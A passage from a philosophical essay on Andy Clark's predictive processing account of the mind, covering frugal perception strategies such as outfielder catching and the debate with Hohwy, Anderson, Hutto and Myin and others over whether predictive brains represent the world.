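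The less demanding method may also rely on the surroundings to store information. In 1997, two years before his model of the visual cortex with Rao appeared, Dana Ballard and colleagues published a study of this. Participants copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen by dragging blocks one at a time from a reserve area, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They often looked at the pattern both before and after picking up a block, although they could have remembered the colour and position from one look. This suggests that each glance supplied only the colour or only the position. When the computer changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they usually failed to notice, even if they had looked at that block many times. Changing the demands of the task also changed how much participants relied on looking rather than remembering.

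The experiment is good evidence that people save memory by looking again. In Clark's explanation, the brain predicts with high confidence that the pattern will supply each detail when it is needed, and this prediction drives the eye movement. This explanation fits the results, but a brain could also learn when to look without predicting what it will see.

### Enacting a world by sampling

People who copy the blocks choose their input by choosing where to look. Clark uses this to make sense of the enactivist idea that creatures bring forth their worlds. A creature moves its body and sense organs to obtain the stimulation it predicts, and its model needs to account only for the part of the world it samples. Because the samples tend to confirm the predictions that led to them, creatures with different models can live in the same place and keep finding evidence for different "worlds". A birdwatcher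 and a mushroom picker in the same wood, for instance, would each learn a lot that the other missed.

People also change what there is to sample by building houses and roads, inventing notations, and training one another to use them. Clark mentions technologies that learn from a person's past searches and offer suitable options, which reduces what the person has to predict. The generative model that develops in these surroundings in turn shapes how people build and search.

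Clark's account makes the idea of enacting a world something scientists could study, but it is weaker than Thompson's claim that a perceiver's activity helps make the objects of perception what they are. Sampling determines which mushrooms a person finds, but the mushrooms were already there. Building does create new objects, but someone who thinks the brain contains a detailed inner copy of the world can accept that too.

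### Are real brains frugal?

These arguments show that a predictive brain could be frugal, but not that human brains are. Clark wrote in another post, *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (The Brains Blog, 2015), that nobody knew how much of the brain works by multi-level prediction, particularly below the cortex. Even where the machinery for this exists, the brain may sometimes use a simple feed-forward method instead.

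Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton (2019), in *Andy Clark and His Critics*, describe Clark's project as an attempt to unify the embodied mind's "rag bag of tricks and stratagems" under a few principles. This breadth is attractive, but it makes the theory hard to test. If the theory is compatible with rich models, simple rules and everything in between, an experiment that finds any one of them doesn't count against it. To be testable on this point, the theory has to specify when the brain will use each strategy.

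Belousov and colleagues proposed a more definite account of catching in 2016. Their simulated catcher chooses its movements to make the best use of noisy observations. It corrects itself continuously in some conditions and runs to a predicted landing point in others, for example when it has little time to watch the ball. As *Computational elements of natural vision* reports, this one model reproduces the behaviour that researchers had attributed to several rules of thumb, without measuring the angles those rules mention. So a fielder whose path fits Chapman's rule isn't necessarily following it.

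*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) challenges Clark's main example more directly. Eleven participants in virtual reality ran to meet footballs that started 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from where the participant had been standing. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. Chapman's rule does not use the strength of gravity, so the researchers compared it with a model that does. Their model estimates when and where the ball will land from what the fielder sees, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball, and it updates the estimate as the fielder runs.

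The participants' paths changed with gravity in a way that the model predicted and a generalised version of Chapman's rule did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. But under normal gravity the two predict nearly the same paths, so Aguado and López-Moliner see no conflict with the 2009 experiment. The result may not carry over fully to a baseball field, because the participants had only a few metres to run, received no feedback on whether they succeeded, and chased balls that met no air resistance.

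If it does, fielders do estimate the landing point, and Clark loses his best example of a task that people solve without such an estimate. He would still have an example of frugality, because the new model needs only a handful of visual quantities and two physical constants, far less than a detailed inner copy of the scene. Aguado and López-Moliner also suspect that the brain could get the strength of gravity from visual cues, without having to represent an expected value for it.

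Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach the ball. If they had only Chapman's rule, they could recognise a ball as out of reach only once they were running at top speed and its image was still accelerating. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, asked participants to call "no" as soon as they thought they could not catch a ball. They called while still running below their top speed, so they must have been using other information. This fits Clark's picture of a brain with several methods, but it also means that the one that needs the least computation does not handle the whole task.

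### Hohwy, Orlandi and Lee, and Anderson

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy defends a conservative reading of predictive processing. In his 2013 book *The Predictive Mind*, he wrote that the brain reproduces the causal structure of the world in a layered model. In *Quick’n’Lean or Slow and Rich?* (2019), he argues that predictive processing cannot do what Clark wants without rich internal representations and without rationally combining prior knowledge with new input. He accepts Clark's image of a brain that surfs its uncertainty, but thinks a picture of slow, plodding world-modelling is just as valid.

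Clark's account of strategy selection partly supports this objection. Before a fielder can rely on a simple rule, she has to recognise that the batter has hit a fly ball, that it is coming her way and that no teammate is better placed to catch it. Her brain may need a lot of knowledge to set the right precisions. Clark could say that a practised player picks up most of this from simple cues. He also never denied that brains have rich models, and he presented the ability to combine them with simple methods as a strength of the theory. He and Hohwy therefore disagree mainly about how much modelling must go on in the background while the fielder runs.

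Nico Orlandi and Geoff Lee called their chapter in the same book *How Radical Is Predictive Processing?* Clark had partly answered that question in 2015, when he admitted that his label left the mathematics unchanged. If the equations are the same on both readings, the case for the radical one has to rest on what real brains predict. Clark still wanted to combine the two traditions. The full title of his *Replies to critics* refers to a search for the "Embodied, Extended, Enactive, Predictive (EEE-P) Mind".

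Michael Anderson shares Clark's aims but thinks Clark kept too much of the conservative picture. Anderson's *Of Bayes and Bullets* starts with the use of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to aim artillery. Observers report where the shells landed, and a computer calculates how to adjust the gun. The computer has no beliefs about the target, but its adjustments bring the shells closer. Anderson suggests that similar updating in the brain may serve to adjust behaviour until it reaches its goal, and need not be an inference about what lies outside the skull.

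Anderson finds two incompatible accounts of perception in Clark's 2016 book *Surfing Uncertainty*. Clark describes the brain as an "action-oriented engagement machine", but he also calls perception controlled hallucination and writes that the system has direct access only to its own sensory states. Clark hopes to keep perceivers in touch with the world by balancing predictions against the sensory signal. Anderson replies that this signal carries only errors. Amplifying it would make the brain correct its predictions faster, but the predictions would still determine what the person perceives.

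This objection is weaker than it looks, because a prediction and its error together contain everything in the input. Anderson would answer that neither has any meaning by itself. He draws on Susan Oyama, who argued that the information for building an organism arises as its genes and environment interact, rather than being stored in either. The same gene may lead to an eye in one part of the body and a limb in another. Anderson holds that the content of perception likewise arises as the sensory signal interacts with what the brain and body are already doing.

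Anderson concludes that a percept is about a particular thing if the creature uses it to guide its actions towards that thing. A fielder's visual state is about the ball because it guides her running and reaching for the ball. Anderson admits that part of his case against Hohwy assumes, without defending it, that any theory that cuts perceivers off from the world must contain a mistake. His positive proposal does not depend on that assumption. It lets him hold that perception has content while rejecting the idea that the brain has to infer what the world is like.

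## Do predictive brains represent? The dispute since 2013

Anderson wanted to keep content in perception but drop inference, while Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin wanted to drop both. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argued that only minds shaped by language and culture have content, and that philosophers who find it in basic perception attribute to simple minds something that develops later. In a review of the book, Roberts (2013) observed that this view leaves content only to the most linguistically sophisticated forms of thought and perception.

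### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin call their main argument the hard problem of content. Hutto (2015), in *REC*, gives its premises, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A scientific account of the mind may appeal only to things that science can recognise.
2. The only kind of information that meets this standard is covariance, in which one state varies lawfully with another, as a tree's rings do with its age.
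3. Covariance is not content, because it doesn't by itself make anything true or false.
4. Anyone who explains basic minds by content must therefore identify a natural process that adds it.
5. Nobody has identified one.
6. So there is no good reason to explain basic minds by content.

According to Hutto, even committed defenders of representation accept the third step. Most of the dispute concerns the fifth, which is a judgment about the theories proposed so far. The argument therefore puts the burden of proof on those who believe in content, but does not show that they could never meet it.

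Their best candidate is teleosemantics, which derives content from biological function. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small moving things, and the frog snaps at them. Frogs inherited this mechanism because the small moving things were usually food. On a teleosemantic theory, the response represents food, and it misrepresents when the frog snaps at a lead pellet.

Hutto objects that this history may explain why the response is directed at food, but doesn't make the response a claim that food is present. He also argues that a state's history cannot affect what it does now. A perfectly forged banknote works in a vending machine as well as a real one, although only the real one has the right origin. Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known version of the theory, agrees that having a function is "a causally impotent fact" about a thing. Content of this kind could help explain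 why frogs have the mechanism, but not how it works.

The second objection is less damaging if content serves a different purpose. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that describing a system's content helps explain how it interacts with its surroundings, which a description of its internal wiring leaves out. Hutto replies that teleosemantics shows only that a system is connected to certain things, not how. He keeps the part of the theory he thinks works, that basic minds are directed at particular things because of their evolutionary and personal history, but he denies that they have any content about those things.

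### Clark's proposal for peace

In his 2015 paper, Clark mentioned Hutto and Myin among the critics of representation but did not discuss the hard problem. He instead offered enactivists a compromise, which he developed in *Predicting Peace* (2015), a reply to the philosopher Michael Madary. The representation that Varela, Thompson and Rosch rejected was an action-neutral copy of a pre-existing world. Clark argued that the models in a predictive brain are nothing like that. A good model is one that keeps the organism within a "window of viability", the range of conditions in which it can survive.

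On Clark's account, each level of the brain learns a compressed way to predict the level below. He calls these nested compressions internal representations. A city street also has a nested structure, since it contains shops, cars and people, which have parts of their own. Early neural networks coped badly with such structure. Programs that manipulated symbols handled it easily but often failed when they had to act quickly in the real world. A predictive brain can capture it level by level, up to such things as weather fronts, elections and marriages.

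Clark doubted that ordinary language could express what many inner states represent. A single state may combine an estimate of how things are with an estimate of its own reliability, while also prompting an action. The sentence "There is a cup on the table" captures little of this. *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, by Wiese, distinguishes mathematical contents, such as a probability distribution, from cognitive contents, which concern things like cups. Mathematics may precisely describe a state that English can't. But a probability distribution isn't about cups until something connects it to them, and the hard problem of content concerns that connection.

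Clark kept models in his account mainly because he thought they explain why creatures succeed. If scientists stopped mentioning models, he wrote, "what remains is just the picture of complex looping dynamics". One could trace every loop through brain, body and world and still not understand why the loops help the creature survive. On Clark's view, they help because the brain, by reducing prediction error, picks up the patterns in its input that matter to the creature. He could not see how to explain this without models, but he did not claim that it was impossible.

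### Hutto's reply

Hutto rejected the compromise but kept much of the theory. He proposed to "RECtify" it, a pun on Radically Enactive Cognition (REC), his name for radical enactivism. In his version, the brain still anticipates its input and adjusts to mismatches, but its anticipations have no content.

He pointed out that representations geared to action are still representations. Clark had compared them with what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe a situation and direct behaviour at once. If an inner state describes a cup as within reach and also prompts the hand to grasp it, it still describes the cup. So showing that the brain's models are geared to action doesn't support the view that they have no content.

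Hutto found the same difficulty in Clark's guessing game about the vase. Clark had suggested that the error signal amounts to the message that there is a vase of flowers, but the flowers aren't yellow. This makes sense in the game because both players speak English, but neurons only become more or less active. Hutto thinks Clark must either explain how their activity comes to carry such a message or stop describing it that way.

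In Hutto's version, experience changes the brain so that it is ready for some inputs and not others, and a surprise is an input it wasn't ready for. People often stumble as they step onto a stopped escalator, even though they can see it isn't moving. Their bodies are ready for a moving step, but it would be odd to say they believe the step is moving. The example fits Hutto's account well, though a defender of representation can reply that the motor system makes a false prediction separate from the person's beliefs.

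Hutto thinks his version also avoids a problem for Hohwy. Hohwy holds that the brain can never compare its estimates with the world, so it has to infer the hidden causes of its input. Hutto asks how a brain so cut off could think about those causes, rather than only about its own sensory signals. This is less of a problem for Clark, because he thinks action puts perceivers in touch with the world.

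Hutto would also give up trying to explain all adaptive behaviour as the reduction of prediction error. If creatures aimed only to reduce error, their best strategy would seem to be sitting in a dark room where nothing happens. Defenders usually reply that creatures have built-in expectations, such as being fed, so starving in the dark would produce a great deal of error. Clark adds that staying alive may require a creature to explore and disrupt its own routines. These replies keep the principle, but much of the explanation then depends on whatever gave the creature its expectations.

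### Bootstrap heaven or hell?

Clark had argued that prediction is a kind of "bootstrap heaven", using the example of learning grammar by predicting words. Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, asked how a brain could start to guess, a predicament he called "bootstrap hell". Someone who guesses the next word of a sentence already understands other words. A brain that has learned nothing receives only changing signals, and it seems to need some idea of what they are about before it can learn anything about the world from its errors.

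This difficulty is easy to miss in brain-scanning experiments. Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong showed people striped patterns at eight different angles, and a computer learned to tell from activity in the visual cortex which angle a person was seeing. The experiment shows that the activity covaries with the angle, which Hutto accepts, but not that the cortex contains a message about the angle. The computer learned from examples that the experimenters had labelled with the correct angles, and the brain has no such labels.

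The argument fails, however, as an objection to the learning process itself. Rao and Ballard's network learned to pick out edges with no prior understanding of its input, only a way to reduce error. Hutto can accept this too, as an example of how much a network can learn without content. The question is whether the trained network has content that the untrained one lacked, which is the hard problem of content again.

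Piekarski (2017) answered Hutto's paper, which had already appeared online, in a commentary of the same title. He read Hutto as separating the contentful predictions that people make from the contentless expectations of their brains. He argued that this line can't be drawn in a layered model, because lower-level predictions depend on the content of higher-level ones. But an effect need not share the content of its cause. When a written order makes a soldier's leg muscles contract, for example, the contraction doesn't have the order's content. Piekarski conceded that having conditions of satisfaction is not enough to solve the hard problem. For a fuller solution he pointed to Marcin Miłkowski, who holds that content plays a causal role because it allows a system to correct its mistaken predictions. Hutto would ask why the correction requires content and not just a mismatch between signals.

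### Useful models and real ones

In *Predicting Peace*, Clark writes that inner states have content because of how they "lock embodied agents onto properties and features of their worlds". But Hutto also thinks basic minds lock on to things, so Clark would have to explain why locking on to something makes a state accurate or inaccurate about it. He doesn't do this in the paper.

The philosopher Anthony Chemero distinguishes the claim that the best explanations of cognition refer to representations from the claim that brains contain them. Clark's argument from explanation supports only the first. Someone can accept that claim and still treat representations as a useful fiction, like the average family in demography. Clark may reply that when an explanation works this well, the things it refers to probably exist. Explanatory success is often a good reason to believe in something unobserved,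 but Hutto can agree that the inner structures exist and deny only that they have content.

Suppose a rat has learned a maze and someone closes a gap in one of the walls. The rat runs to where the gap used to be. Clark can say that its inner map is now inaccurate, while Hutto can say that a structure in its brain no longer fits the maze. Both explain the failure by the same mismatch. If a state is accurate whenever it fits what it has the function of fitting, Hutto has already granted most of what Clark needs. But Clark has not shown that the rat's brain meets a stricter standard, on which accuracy requires something closer to making a claim. On the less demanding standard, radical enactivism changes the vocabulary of predictive processing more than the theory. Gärtner and Clowes (2017), in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*, also ask what Hutto's revision adds to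 the theory, and deny that it is a revolution.

### Prediction without representation

Other philosophers have tried to supply the explanation that Clark could not see how to give. Shaun Gallagher, Hutto and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the brain is one part of a system that includes the body and its surroundings, and helps the whole system respond. Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld hold that an anticipating brain prepares the creature for the actions its surroundings offer, and deny that it resembles a scientist testing hypotheses. Michael Kirchhoff and Ian Robertson argued in 2018 that reducing prediction error produces covariance between brain and world but no content. Similarly, two pendulum clocks on the same beam gradually fall into step, so the position of one pendulum becomes a good guide to the position of the other, but neither clock represents the other.

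Nico Orlandi makes a similar point about the assumptions of the visual system. People tend to see shading as if light came from above. The brain might store this assumption as knowledge, or its wiring might simply produce the effect because light has usually come from above. Orlandi still thinks the end product of vision represents the world, so this argument removes representation only from the process. Readings of this kind work best when the creature can keep sensing what it is dealing with, as a fielder does with the ball. They have more trouble with a creature that plans a route to somewhere it can't sense, since nothing there is coupled to its brain at the time. Hutto and Myin can attribute some human planning to language, but that doesn't explain planning in other animals.

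### Models as maps

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, gives the most detailed argument that the brain's models are representations. He starts from the ordinary map, which has four features:

- Its parts stand in relations that match the relations between places.
- It guides the user's actions because of this match.
- People can use it away from the terrain.
- They can discover its mistakes when it leads them astray.

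He argues that a generative model has all four. It might contain a variable for tigers, linked to the probabilities of stripes, sharp teeth and roaring, and these links would mirror how real tigers affect the senses. The model guides action, and the brain can also use it in imagination. If the brain mistakes a live tiger for a plush toy, the resulting prediction errors are evidence of the mistake.

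Gładziejewski insists on all four features because a match alone is not enough for representation. A key matches its lock, but nobody thinks it represents the lock. Hutto uses the same comparison against him. If the fit between key and lock explains why the door opens, the fit between a model and the world may explain successful action without any appeal to content. The ability to detect mistakes is supposed to distinguish maps from keys, but a key that won't turn also reveals a bad fit. Error detection can therefore distinguish them only if the failure shows that the model was inaccurate and not merely unhelpful, and Hutto disputes that it does.

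Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, build on Gładziejewski's account, but Facchin (2021), in *Are Generative Models Structural Representations?*, thinks the account's first condition lacks support. To show that a generative model matches the world, Gładziejewski treats the model as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in which each point stands for one thing. But a graph is a mathematical object and cannot cause behavior, such as running from a tiger, so the match has to hold between the world and something physical in the brain.

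Facchin thinks artificial neural networks count against the idea, although they might seem to provide an example of it. A network trained first on dogs and then on cats stores what it learns about both in the same connections. Each connection contributes to many memories, and each memory is spread over many connections, so the parts of the network do not correspond one to one with things in the world. Rao and Ballard described the model in their network as distributed in this way. Facchin admits that a generative model also includes the network's changing activity, which might match the world better. He concludes that the case for structural representation is unproven, but he does not rule out that the brain has it. Gładziejewski's case would be stronger if recordings showed that patterns of brain activity are related to one another in the same way as the things they track, though Hutto could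 still deny that the patterns had content.

### Enactivists against radical enactivism

In 2021 Noë criticised Hutto and Myin from the enactivist side. He says they infer that because nothing inside an animal represents the sunset, the animal's experience has no content concerning the sunset. This follows only if the content of an experience has to be represented in the head. Enactivists were supposed to reject that assumption, so Noë accuses Hutto and Myin of relying on the internalism they oppose.

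Noë thinks Hutto and Myin's view leaves animals without a world. If animals' experiences are neither accurate nor inaccurate about anything, they resemble the sense data of older philosophy, which were sensations with no connection of their own to the surroundings. Hutto and Myin anticipate this objection and answer that evolutionary history directs basic minds at things. Noë doubts that history can settle what those things are. What an animal's ancestors ate can be described as meat or as unspoiled meat, and evolution does not determine which of the two the animal's states are about. He raises this problem against theories of representation, but it applies equally to Hutto's claim that minds can be directed at targets without having content.

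Noë is right about the inference. Whether an animal perceives the sunset and whether part of its brain represents the sunset are independent questions. His own account is less definite. He says the world is present to perceivers because they have skilful access to it, but he rejects representation even as an account of language. He therefore still has to explain how an experience can be mistaken.

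Critics also object to the line Hutto and Myin draw between basic minds and minds with language. In their 2017 book *Evolving Enactivism*, they say thought with content has properties found nowhere else in nature. *From Deed to Word* replies that using language is a further extension of action and not different in kind. Reviewing *Evolving Enactivism*, Thompson complains that Hutto and Myin spend much of the book criticising other theories and do not build a positive account from the ground up.

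Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer object to the mathematics behind Friston's version of predictive processing. In his free energy principle, Friston treats a living thing as a system that keeps returning to a limited range of states, and he derives the reduction of prediction error from this. They reply that organisms also change what they need to survive. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, for example, does not return to its earlier states. They doubt that the principle can describe such changes, so removing representations from the theory would not satisfy them. Clark is less vulnerable to this objection than Friston, because his case for frugal, action-based prediction does not require the free energy principle to be true of every living thing.
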